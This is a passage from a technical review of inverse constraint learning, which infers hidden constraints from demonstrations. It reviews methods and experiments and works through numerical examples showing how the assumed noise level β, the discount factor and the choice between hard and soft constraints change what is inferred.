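| 16 | 5.0 | 20% |
| 100 | 22,000 | 0.005% |

The rule accepts constraints on almost no evidence when there is only one demonstration, and it can reject nearly certain constraints when there are many. If an unconstrained agent would use a path 5% of the time and none of 1,000 demonstrations uses it, the likelihood ratio favors the path being closed by more than 10²² to 1. The rule still rejects this constraint because 5% is below the minimum.

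*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that takes the amount of data into account. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method infers a constraint that is at least as restrictive as the true one with that confidence. The user can also find out whether there are too few demonstrations and collect more. The constraint may still be too strict, since forbidding everything would satisfy the guarantee, so the user also has to check that an agent can do the task well under the inferred constraint.

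### A simulated grid and 16 walkers

Scobee and Sastry first tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and tries to reach the bottom-right corner by a short path, moving one square at a time in any of eight directions. Some squares have a green or blue feature. The true system forbids certain squares, actions and features, and the nominal MDP leaves these constraints out. The researchers drew 100 demonstrations from the true system.

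With a threshold of 0.1, the method selected constraints of all three kinds, and they matched true ones. It missed some true constraints, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. This move takes the agent away from the goal, so an unconstrained agent would hardly ever make it. Its absence from the data is therefore little evidence of a ban, and p is close to 0.

Missing this constraint does little harm as long as the task stays the same, because agents would avoid the move anyway. But if agents had to get from the bottom-right corner to the top-left instead, the forbidden move would become the most useful one, and the inferred model would predict that they use it constantly.

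The researchers then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, repeating each test with ten independent samples. Lower thresholds increased the share of selected constraints that were false, and more demonstrations reduced it, as expected from the table above. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the data extremely well, but many of them were false.

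This experiment favours the method, because the simulated agent follows the noise model the method assumes. The second experiment used 16 volunteers, who walked across a room around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide, took the reward function from earlier walks without the obstacle, and considered only constraints on squares.

The method found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three open squares as forbidden. This is unsurprising with 16 demonstrations, because an open square that 10% of unconstrained walkers would cross has almost a one in five chance of going unvisited, and a room has many squares where this could happen.

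The method also missed some squares under the obstacle. Once it had forbidden some of them, the model already predicted that few people would reach the others, so forbidding those too would have improved the fit very little. A lower threshold might have added them, along with more false constraints. The inferred constraints therefore predict where people will walk better than they show the shape of the obstacle.

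### When actions can misfire

The derivation so far assumes that each action has only one possible result. If results are random, the trajectory model treats the agent as though it could influence its luck, as the coin-toss example showed. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, David McPherson, Kaylene Stocking and Shankar Sastry therefore rebuilt the method on the soft-Q model.

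Their algorithm compares the soft value of each state with and without a candidate constraint. Write F(s) for exp(V_C(s) − V(s)), where V_C is the soft value under the constraint and β is 1. At the last step F is 1 everywhere. One then works backwards with a modified form of the soft Bellman equation:

F(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × exp( Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) log F(s′) )

The first sum covers only the actions that the constraint permits, π is the policy without the new constraint, and F(s′) is the value one step later. The method selects the candidate constraint with the lowest F in the starting state. If every action has only one possible result, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and F is the probability that an agent following π never violates the constraint. This probability is 1−p in the original method, so F at the fork is 0.177 for the constraint that closes the short route.

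When an action's outcome is random, the formula takes the geometric mean of F over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. McPherson and colleagues leave out discounting, so this example uses γ = 1 and a penalty of 0.77 per step, which also gives 82% short trips. Suppose a bus drops the traveller at one of two such forks with equal probability, and the candidate constraint closes the short route only at the first. F is 0.177 at the first fork and 1 at the second, so F for the bus ride is √(0.177 × 1), or about 0.42. Each demonstration is then evidence for the closure by a factor of 1/0.42, or about 2.4 to 1.

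In fact, a long trip from the first fork is evidence of 5.7 to 1, while a trip from the second fork is no evidence. The two calculations agree if the bus stops once at each fork, because 2.4 squared is about 5.7. The formula rescales the likelihood by the same factor only on average, although McPherson and colleagues present it as doing so for every demonstration. With few demonstrations, the candidate with the lowest F may not be the one that makes the data most likely.

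One backward pass computes both the ordinary soft values and F for every candidate, so the computation grows with problem size at the same rate as in the deterministic method. McPherson and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction. To allow for such slips, they had a forbidden square rule out only actions with more than a 25% chance of leading into it.

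With 100 demonstrations, the first few constraints raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth constraint was true, so stopping when the gains dropped would have missed it. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered. McPherson and colleagues write that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth round, but in the caption to their results they mention further constraints outside the demonstrated area that it did not find.

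### From squares to continuous movement

A grid has a finite number of states that could be forbidden, but a robot arm or a human body moves through a continuous space. Stocking and colleagues handled this by dividing the space into cells. They first tested this on a pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed of rotation. For each cell and each possible push, they simulated the pendulum for a short time from the centre of the cell and recorded where it ended up. They also recorded the regions it passed through, so that the simulated agent could not jump over a forbidden region between two time steps.

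One of 100 candidate regions was the true constraint, and after nine demonstrations it was typically among the five most likely. This held even with only 100 cells, as long as the time step was long enough for the pendulum to leave its cell. With shorter time steps, most moves ended in the cell where they began, and the method did poorly.

Stocking and colleagues also tested their method on a four-dimensional pendulum that can change its length, a simple model of a person standing up from a chair. Stocking and colleagues hope that constraints inferred from such movements could help locate the cause of a patient's back pain. After five simulated demonstrations, the two most likely regions lined up with the true one. The study included no patients, and a person in pain may avoid a movement that is still possible, so it is again unclear whether an avoided movement is impossible or only disliked.

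The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At ten cells per dimension, a robot described by 18 numbers would need 10¹⁸ cells. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids dividing the state space into cells by training a neural network to imitate an unconstrained, noisily optimal agent. The observer then estimates p for each candidate constraint by sampling trajectories and counting how many violate the constraint. One of the paper's tests used a person driving a model car.

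Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also dropped the list of candidates. They train a network to give each state-action pair a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and alternate between two steps:

1. Train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding pairs with low scores.
2. Compare the agent's trajectories with the demonstrations. Lower the scores of pairs that the agent uses and the demonstrators don't, and raise the scores of pairs that the demonstrators use.

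The training objective also rewards high scores, which discourages the network from forbidding too much. This serves the same purpose as the size penalty that Scobee and Sastry found took too much computation to calculate exactly. Liu and colleagues describe alternating between training an agent and updating the constraint as the field's general pattern.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with 18 and 113 state dimensions. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint stopped them from going back more than three units. The method and an adapted imitation-learning method both matched the expert's reward.

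The two methods gave different results when the researchers applied the constraints they had learned from the second robot, a four-legged "ant", to a different robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Only the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method let the new robots perform as well as an expert. The constraint from the imitation method produced no violations, but the robots earned less reward than ones that ignored the constraint, apparently because it forbade too much. Counting violations alone would not have revealed this overfitting.

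### What demonstrations can reveal about the danger itself

Most of these papers describe their aim as recovering the constraint that the expert obeys. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result is usually a larger set, the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable. For example, a driver who avoids trees also avoids heading for a tree at 100 km/h from two metres away, since a crash is then inevitable.

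The core of the proof is that an expert who avoids failure has the same optimal policies as one who avoids the whole tube. The first never enters the tube, because every trajectory from there ends in failure. For example, a traveller who knows about the fallen tree at A never enters A. The second also avoids failure, because the tube includes the failure states. No number of demonstrations can therefore distinguish the two experts.

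The tube depends on what the demonstrator can do. A car with better brakes can safely enter states from which a heavy truck could not avoid failure, so a constraint learned from the truck would be too strict for the car, and one learned from the car would be too lenient for the truck. Anwar and colleagues were probably able to transfer a constraint between robots because it was a simple limit on position and they trained the network for that test on position alone.

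An engineer working with the system that produced the demonstrations may want the tube, since a controller has to act before failure becomes inevitable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to train control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system within a set of safe states.

### Recent changes to the method

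*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to Scobee and Sastry's original. It drops the assumptions that the observer knows the reward function and that all demonstrators share it. The algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups, learns a reward function for each group, and greedily adds the constraints that best explain all the groups together.

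In one test on a 6-by-6 grid, ten demonstrations came from an agent that liked grass and ten from an agent that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several dry squares that neither agent had visited. Shah and colleagues got the fewest false positives at 2.0, the highest threshold they tried. With a single group of demonstrators, however, the algorithm at that threshold marks a square as forbidden only if more than 86% of unconstrained trips would cross it, so it will miss most real constraints.

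On a 5-by-5 grid, Shah and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.027 for the inferred constraints, against 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of demonstrator explains little of this improvement, since the error was 0.027 when they fitted one reward function to everyone and 0.023 when they fitted two. Learning the rewards from the data is probably more important.

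Several groups now use constraint inference to help robots work together. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that watches two others carry an object and then replaces one of them. The remaining partner has a hidden fault, such as a joint that cannot turn fully. Ye and colleagues write that an action the partner never takes may be "physically infeasible or simply unnecessary for the task".

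They reduce this ambiguity by also observing the healthy robot, which has to compensate for its partner's fault. They list up to 2,665 possible faults, calculate how probable each one makes both robots' actions, and combine the results with a prior. The calculation also averages over several noise levels. Each candidate describes a complete fault, and the observer compares all of them, so it doesn't need to build up a set greedily or decide when to stop.

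In the hardest of three simulated tasks, the average fraction of the constraint that the method got wrong fell from 0.19 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. In a task with two fixed robot arms, including the healthy robot's actions roughly halved the error. When the observing robot then carried the object around new obstacles with the same partner, it succeeded in 63% to 93% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 70% to 96% for a robot that knew the true fault. These are good results, but the demonstrations came from the same model of noisy choice that the inference used, and the true fault was always among the candidates it considered.

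In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) infer constraints while the robots are moving. They assume the other robots use safety filters, which modify unsafe actions. An observer who knows how the filter works can infer the constraint from the modified action. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the inference converges under certain conditions and test it on four-legged robots.

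*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* infers constraints by assuming the demonstrator is optimal, instead of using a likelihood. The method learns the system's dynamics from the demonstrations, then makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and predicts the results. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward than the original, the method treats it as a likely constraint violation, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have used it.

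The observer therefore gets examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone violating the constraint. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 71% of their combined area, compared with 43% for the best earlier method that also learns only from recorded data. On five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the inferred constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than agents trained with that earlier method.

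The argument is conclusive only if the demonstrator is perfectly optimal. An observer who assumed this would infer from a single long trip that the short route was closed, but under the Boltzmann rule the same trip favors a closure by only 5.7 to 1.

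## How the assumed noise changes the inferred constraints

The evidence for a constraint depends on how often an unconstrained demonstrator would have used the forbidden option, which the observer has to calculate from an assumed noise model. Scobee and Sastry start with β in their formula for the probability of a trajectory, then drop it "without loss of generality", assuming the reward function already reflects it.

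An observer who infers rewards can safely drop β, because choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. An observer who infers constraints is given the reward function, so if β is dropped, the reward's units have to match the demonstrator's real noise. Scobee and Sastry mention "minimize time to the goal" as a typical reward for a generic nominal MDP. Suppose the long route takes two minutes longer than the short one. If the observer leaves out β and measures time in minutes, one trip by the long route favours a closure of the short route by 8.4 to 1. The ratio is about 2 to 1 if time is measured in hours, and about 10⁵² to 1 if it is measured in seconds.

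Scobee and Sastry's experiments avoid this problem. Their simulated demonstrations came from the same model they used for inference, and they learned the walkers' reward function, including its scale, from walks without the obstacle. Anwar and colleagues build on the same likelihood and keep β in the formula as a given parameter.

### A β that is too high closes good routes

With γ = 0.9, one trip by the long route from fork F favours the short route being closed over its being open by 1 + exp(1.539β) to 1. Suppose both routes are actually open, the traveller's true β is 1, and the observer declares the short route closed once the evidence reaches 20 to 1.

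| Assumed β | Evidence from one long trip | Long trips needed | Chance that the traveller's first trips are all long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 5.7 to 1 | 2 | 3% |
| 2 | 23 to 1 | 1 | 18% |
| 5 | 2,200 to 1 | 1 | 18% |

With the correct β, a threshold of 20 to 1 limits the chance of a false closure to 1 in 20, because the likelihood ratio is the reciprocal of the probability that an unconstrained traveller would produce the same trips. This guarantee fails if β is wrong. An observer who assumes β = 5 reports odds of 2,200 to 1 in favour of a false closure, and makes this mistake on almost one trip in five. Assuming twice the true β is enough to cause the same error rate.

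The chance of at least one error grows with the number of constraints the observer considers. On a map with ten such forks and one recorded trip through each, an observer who assumes β = 5 has an 86% chance of concluding that at least one open route is closed. With the correct β and two trips through each fork, the chance is 27%.

### A β that is too low closes bad routes

Now suppose the long route is open and the traveller has β = 3, so takes it on only 1% of trips. The observer assumes β = 1 and would expect 18% if the route were open. After 16 short trips in a row, the observer calculates that the evidence favours a closure by 22 to 1, although a traveller with β = 3 makes 16 short trips in a row 85% of the time when the route is open. With the correct β, the observer would need 305 short trips in a row to reach 20 to 1.

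This mistake does no harm while the short route stays open, because the traveller would hardly ever use the long one. If a tree then blocks the short route, the observer will wrongly predict that the traveller can't reach the goal.

### Why advice about rewards need not apply to constraints

Research on inferring rewards usually recommends a low β when the true value is unknown. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who gave several kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, in grids with coloured squares. Overestimating β made the inferred rewards much worse, while underestimating it did less damage. They also give a mathematical argument for choosing a low β, but only part of that argument applies to constraints.

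When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function provably falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The likelihood of the hypothesis that both routes are open falls in the same way, which is why the evidence from one long trip grows so quickly in the table.

They also argue that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate for any assumed β. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward, so the claim does not always hold. If a traveller always takes the short route, a reward of 20 for arrival fits better than the true reward of 10 at any positive β. This mistake is mild because both rewards favour the short route. In constraint inference, the same perfect traveller is the worst case for an observer who assumes too low a β. Because the traveller never takes the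 long route, an observer who assumes β = 1 will always conclude after 16 trips that the long route is closed.

Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β more systematically. In their main experiments, they gave the method the same β that had generated the demonstrations. For this test, they tried every combination of true and assumed β from four values, which produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in small grids. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. The score was the difference between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly optimal action.

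With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more demonstrations, the size of the error in β explained the results better, but a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. Bajgar and colleagues leave estimating β together with the Q-values to future work.

A low β helps here because it makes each observed action weaker evidence, which leaves more influence to the prior over rewards. In constraint inference, a low β also implies that the demonstrator will often take bad actions, so the absence of those actions counts as evidence that they are forbidden. The experiment couldn't have detected such false bans. It inferred rewards with every action available, and its score depended on the probability of the best action, which a false ban on a bad action barely affects.

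In another respect, constraints are easier to infer than rewards, because the inference is less sensitive to small errors in the behaviour model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2023 result that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in that model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. At the fork F, where the reward is known, raising the assumed β from 1 to 1.1 only changes the strength of the evidence from one long trip from 5.7:1 to 6.4:1.

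### A wrong discount factor or the wrong model

An error in the assumed γ affects the inferred constraints through the same calculation. A traveller with β = 1 and γ = 0.99 takes the long route 45% of the time. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the short route is closed after two long trips, and the first two trips are both long 20% of the time. With the correct γ, the observer needs four long trips, which happens 4% of the time. If the true γ is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.99, the observer infers false closures less often but needs twice as many trips to detect a real one.

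The noise model also matters when β and γ are both correct. If the traveller reaches F after ten steps, one long trip still favours a closure by 5.7 to 1 under the soft-Q model. Under the trajectory model with discounted returns, where noise grows along the trip, the ratio is only 2.7 to 1.

The difference is larger for the walker choosing between option A, which has one path worth 10, and option B, which has eight paths worth 9 each. Suppose five demonstrators with β = 1 all avoid A. The trajectory model predicts that an unconstrained walker takes A 25% of the time, so the five demonstrations favour a ban on A by about 4 to 1. The optimal-Q model predicts that an unconstrained walker takes A 73% of the time, so the same demonstrations favour a ban by about 710 to 1.

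At a threshold of 20 to 1, an observer who uses the optimal-Q model bans A after three demonstrations that avoid it. When A is open and the walkers follow the trajectory model, this happens 42% of the time. If instead the observer uses the trajectory model and the walkers follow the optimal-Q model, the observer expects most walkers to take B and bans B after three demonstrations that avoid it. When B is open, this happens 39% of the time.

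All these models assume that the observer records the behaviour exactly. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, study measurement error in the opposite problem, where the observer knows the constraints and infers the objective. A common method assumes that a constraint affected the behaviour only where the demonstrator was exactly on its boundary. Random measurement error means the recorded position almost never is, so the method ignores every constraint and attributes detours to the demonstrator's preferences. Rickenbach and colleagues replace each boundary with a penalty for crossing it. In three simulated systems, this gave better estimates than the usual corrections. Observers looking for unknown constraints face a related problem, because a small recording error can make a demonstrator appear to have walked through an obstacle.

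### What more data can correct

If demonstrators never break constraints and the observer records them correctly, enough data corrects the errors that a wrong β causes in the inferred constraints. A noisy traveller eventually uses every open route, and a single use shows that the route is not closed. A closed route stays unused, and the evidence for its closure grows without limit as long as the assumed model gives some probability to its use if it were open. By contrast, Skalse and Abate's results on inferring rewards show that an error in γ can mislead the observer even with unlimited data.

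Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule prevents part of this correction, because it rejects any constraint that removes less than 9.5% of the probability. If the long route at F really is closed, the method can infer this only when the assumed β is below 1.46, however many demonstrations it has. At higher values, an unconstrained traveller would take the long route too rarely for its closure to meet the 9.5% threshold.

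The assumed β also affects which constraint the method adds first. Suppose the walker has a third option, C, and every demonstrator takes it. Under the trajectory model, banning B removes more probability than banning A when β is below 2.08, because B has eight paths. Above 2.08, banning A removes more, because its path is the best. The ranking of constraints that Scobee and Sastry describe as principled therefore depends on the reward scale.

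### Measuring β where nothing is forbidden

The most direct remedy is to estimate β from behaviour in a setting the observer knows is unconstrained. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that researchers who infer rewards often leave β at 1, and can't estimate it without a separate task whose reward they know. In constraint inference, the observer already knows the reward but needs a task with no constraints, such as Scobee and Sastry's walks without an obstacle.

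Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration by having simulated people give feedback five times for each of four known reward functions. They fitted β to this feedback, then used the fitted value to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked about as well as the true β and, when the feedback was very noisy, much better than assuming β = 1.

In a small study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations, but it made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. A person's β therefore depends on how difficult the task is. If people walk more carefully around an obstacle than through an empty room, a β measured in the empty room will be too low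 for walking around the obstacle.

Calibration needs enough data to include some mistakes. A traveller with β = 1 has a 14% chance of making no long trips in ten. If that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate of β is infinite, and the observer will take a single later long trip as proof of a closure. The noise model was meant to avoid this problem, which comes from assuming perfect optimality.

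The observer must also be right that the calibration setting was unconstrained. Suppose a traveller with β = 3 goes through F every day, and a fallen tree closes the short route on 10% of the calibration days. The observer doesn't know about the tree and treats these long trips as mistakes, which lowers the estimate of β to about 1.4. Later, the observer calculates that one long trip favours a closure by only 9 to 1, when the correct figure is 102 to 1.

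A fitted β can also partly make up for a wrong discount factor γ. Ghosal and colleagues simulated shortsighted people by changing their γ, and found that fitting β gave better rewards than assuming β = 1. But an observer who knew the true γ often did much better still.

Calibrating β at one fork can still leave wrong predictions at others. Suppose the traveller has β = 1 and γ = 0.99, but the observer assumes γ = 0.9. Calibration at fork F gives β ≈ 0.13 and the correct prediction there. At another fork, where the goal is 20 steps away by one branch and 30 by the other, the calibrated model predicts that the traveller takes the shorter branch 53% of the time, but the true figure is 69%. The observer would therefore calculate that five trips by the longer branch favour a closure of the shorter one by 41 to 1, when the correct ratio is 328 to 1.

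### Averaging over β

An observer who can't measure β accurately can average over several values, as Ye and colleagues did when they inferred a robot's hidden fault. Suppose β = 1 and β = 5 are equally likely. If the short route is open, the probability of a long trip is 18% for β = 1 and 0.05% for β = 5, or about 9% on average. One long trip therefore favours a closure by 11 to 1. This is much closer to the 5.7 to 1 for β = 1 than to the 2,200 to 1 for β = 5, because the average depends mostly on the value that makes the trip most likely.

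Averaging over β helps with underestimates of β for the same reason. If β is equally likely to be 1 or 3, 16 short trips in a row favour a closure of the long route by only 2.2 to 1, compared with 22 to 1 if the observer is sure that β = 1. Neither a low nor a high fixed value of β protects against both kinds of false closure.

The observer has to calculate the probability of all of a traveller's trips together for each β, then average over β. If β = 1 and β = 5 are equally likely, two long trips by the same traveller favour a closure by 64 to 1. Averaging over β separately for each trip and multiplying the results gives 127 to 1, because this treats the traveller as having a new β on every trip. The average also needs to include values of β close to the true one.

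A more cautious observer could assume only that the traveller takes the better route at least half the time. If both routes are open, the probability of N long trips in a row is then at most 1 in 2ᴺ, so five long trips are enough for odds of 32 to 1. This bound holds for any noise model that meets the condition, Boltzmann or not. But under this assumption, short trips are no evidence that the long route is closed, because the traveller might always take the short route even when both are open.

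The survey of human feedback also describes adding a fixed probability of error. If the observer assumes that β = 5 and that the traveller picks a route at random on 10% of trips, a long trip has a probability of about 5%. One long trip then favours a closure by just under 20 to 1 instead of 2,200 to 1, so the observer waits for a second trip.

The method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues lets the user choose a confidence level for the constraint, but the likelihood still includes β, so a confidence of 95% is reliable only if the assumed noise is about right.

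### Declaring a limit on mistakes

Some methods replace the noise model with a limit on how far the demonstrator can fall short of the best possible result. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, the limit is 1+δ times the lowest possible cost. If the demonstrator's trajectory has cost c, any trajectory with a cost below c/(1+δ) must be forbidden.

At F, the long trip takes twice as many steps as the short one. If δ is below 1, a single long trip proves that the short route is closed. If δ is 1 or more, no number of long trips can prove this, because the method evaluates each trip separately. The paper acknowledges that a large δ can leave little to learn.

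The paper therefore uses a compromise for people steering a simulated car. It treats trajectories that cost less than 90% of the demonstrated one as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability of being unsafe falls linearly from 1 to 0, so a trajectory with a 5% lower cost is unsafe with probability one half. This is another assumption about how drivers make mistakes, and the error in the inferred constraint was the highest of all the paper's experiments.

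*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards using a limit on average performance. For each demonstrator, the observer declares ε, the largest amount by which that person's policy can fall short of the optimal return. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the declared limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set, and the true reward function stays in it as long as the limits are correct.

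They also prove that maximum entropy methods can fail on such data when β is fixed in advance. In their example, a good demonstrator usually takes the better of two actions, and several bad ones always take the worse. Rewards are nonnegative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two bad demonstrators, the good one takes the better action 90% of the time, and the observer assumes β = 1 for everyone. Together, the demonstrators take the better action only 30% of the time, so the most likely reward function gives the worse action a reward 0.85 higher than the better action's.

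With a declared limit of 0.1 for the good demonstrator, Kim and colleagues' method rules out every reward function that gives the worse action a reward more than 0.11 higher than the better action's. The bad demonstrators' limit of 1 rules out nothing, because the rewards of the two actions can't differ by more than 1. If the observer fixes positive values of β beforehand, enough bad demonstrators will make the maximum entropy method fail.

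This is a fair objection to treating unreliable demonstrators as moderately rational, but it doesn't show that every noise model fails. A limit of 1 gives no information about what a demonstrator wants. By the entropy argument in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, this limit corresponds to β = 0. If the observer had used β = 0 for the bad demonstrators, those demonstrators would not have affected the inferred reward either.

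Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. In one test, each demonstrator knew about a different portal, so none was close to optimal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy. When each new demonstrator knew more portals than the last, the error with 20 demonstrators was 0.002 for their method and 0.330 for maximum entropy.

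The new method was clearly better in both tests, but the comparison may exaggerate its advantage. Kim and colleagues set β to 1 for every demonstrator, on a scale where the rewards for all 2,000 state-action pairs add up to 1. A β calibrated to this scale might have reduced the difference, although no value of β describes someone who doesn't know that a portal exists.

The same kind of limit can be used to infer a closure at F. If both routes are open, the traveller loses 1.539 in value on each long trip. A traveller whose average loss is at most ε can therefore take the long route on at most a fraction ε/1.539 of trips. If ε is 0.272, the average loss of a Boltzmann traveller with β = 1, each long trip favours a closure of the short route by at least 5.7 to 1. This matches the earlier figure but holds for every noise model with an average loss of 0.272 or less. The limit also can't lead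 to a false inference that the long route is closed, because a traveller who never takes that route loses nothing.

The observer still has to choose ε, and its value depends on the reward scale just as β does. If the observer sets ε = 0.05 for the same traveller, one long trip favours a closure by at least 31 to 1, and the observer again infers a false closure on 18% of first trips. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning an unknown ε by starting with a generous limit and gradually lowering it while checking the results on validation data. This is risky when inferring constraints, because a low enough limit makes any imperfect traveller look constrained. An observer who has recorded the traveller on days when both routes were open can set ε from the average loss on those days.

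## Broken constraints, and telling a constraint from a cost

The methods so far need demonstrators who never violate the constraint. That is safe to assume when a fallen tree blocks the route, but people sometimes break rules. Suppose that only a sign closes the short route at the fork F, and that travellers with γ = 0.9 ignore it on one trip in 20. The chance of at least one violation in a record of 100 trips is then 99.4%.

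### One short trip in a hundred

Under a hard constraint, every violation has probability 0. A record of 99 long trips and one short trip therefore has likelihood 0 if the short route is closed, and a million more long trips would not change that. If both routes are open and β = 1, the traveller must have taken the worse route by mistake 99 times out of 100. The probability of this is below 1 in 10⁷⁴, but it isn't 0, so the observer has to conclude that the short route is open.

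Scobee and Sastry's algorithm drops a candidate constraint as soon as one demonstration violates it. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has the same problem with a single mistake. The noise model solves this problem only for mistakes in choosing among permitted routes.

The scores from Anwar and colleagues' network lie strictly between 0 and 1, so one violation multiplies the likelihood by a small number instead of by 0. For the record above, with β = 1, the best-fitting score for the short route is about 0.002. In the likelihood, a score of z has the same effect as subtracting −log(z)/β from the reward, so the penalty here is 6.1. The method is meant for hard constraints, but they act as penalties in its likelihood.

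### Four kinds of constraint

Write C for the set of forbidden state-action pairs. Researchers use at least four definitions of what it means to be constrained by C:

- Under a hard constraint, the agent uses pairs in C with probability 0.
- Under a soft constraint, the agent may use them but pays a finite penalty w(s,a) each time, so its reward is R(s,a) − w(s,a).
- Under a chance constraint, the probability that a trajectory violates C at least once must not exceed a tolerance δ.
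- Under an expected-cost constraint, each pair has a cost c(s,a), and the expected value of c(s₀,a₀) + γc(s₁,a₁) + γ²c(s₂,a₂) + … must not exceed a limit d.

An MDP with the last kind of limit is called a constrained MDP. If costs are never negative, setting d = 0 makes the limit a hard constraint. Papers use the word "soft" differently. Anwar and colleagues call a constraint soft whenever d is above 0, while *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* uses the word for limits that an agent satisfies on average per episode. Here, "soft" always means a finite penalty.

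At F, the agent can break the rule only once per trip. If a violation costs 1, a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 and a cost limit with d = 0.05 both cap short trips at 5%. The two differ when an agent can violate C more than once on a trip. Without discounting, an agent that crosses a forbidden square ten times on one trip in 100 has the same expected cost as one that crosses it once on one trip in ten, but the second is ten times as likely to violate C on a given trip.

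Discounting also gives later violations less weight. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps into the trip counts as only 0.35, so a limit of 0.05 allows it on 14% of trips. This is a strange way to treat a collision, which is just as serious when it happens later.

### How large a penalty explains one violation in twenty

If the sign works as a soft constraint, the observer can calculate the penalty from the share of short trips. The short route is worth 1.539 more than the long one before the penalty w, and the odds of a short trip are 1 to 19, so

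exp(β(1.539 − w)) = 1/19, which gives w = 1.539 + log(19)/β

An observer who assumes β = 1 infers a penalty of 4.5, almost half the value of arriving, and concludes that travellers take the rule seriously but often act carelessly. An observer who assumes β = 5 infers a penalty of only 2.1 and concludes that travellers choose carefully but mind the rule much less. Both models fit the record equally well. For any positive β, though, the record implies that the penalty exceeds 1.539, since travellers would otherwise take the short route at least half the time.

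The difference matters when the stakes change. Suppose that arrival becomes worth 20 instead of 10, perhaps because somebody at the goal needs help. The advantage of the short route doubles to 3.078, and the observers predict:

| Assumed β | Inferred penalty | Predicted share of short trips when arrival is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 53% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 99% |

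If the record contains no violations, the likelihood keeps rising as the penalty grows, so the best estimate is infinite. This does not show that the rule is absolute, because a finite penalty can also make violations rare. With β = 1 and a penalty of 10, a traveller takes the short route about once in 4,700 trips. An observer would need to see about 14,000 trips in a row by the long route to favour a hard closure over this penalty by 20 to 1.

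### Learning penalties from demonstrations

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to penalties. Its opening example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. As in the original method, the observer knows the nominal reward. The algorithm gives every state, action and colour on a grid its own penalty and compares how often the model and the demonstrators meet each of them. Where the model meets one more often than the demonstrators do, the algorithm raises the penalty. At F, the model initially predicts 82% short trips, and the algorithm raises the penalty to 4.5, which brings the prediction down to 5%. The formula has no separate β, so it implicitly sets β to 1 on the scale of the nominal reward.

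The grids had 81 squares. Each straight step cost 4, a diagonal step cost about 5.7, and reaching the goal earned 10. In tests with random grids, Glazier and colleagues chose six constrained squares, placed the start and goal at least eight moves apart, and drew ten sets of 100 demonstrations. They tested both reliable moves and moves with a 10% chance of going in a random direction instead.

They report that the method almost never added false constraints at their preferred threshold. They also say that missed constraints fell strongly as demonstrations increased, but the plotted rate only moves between about 10% and 8%. On hard constraints, the method did better than Scobee and Sastry's with few demonstrations and about equally well with more.

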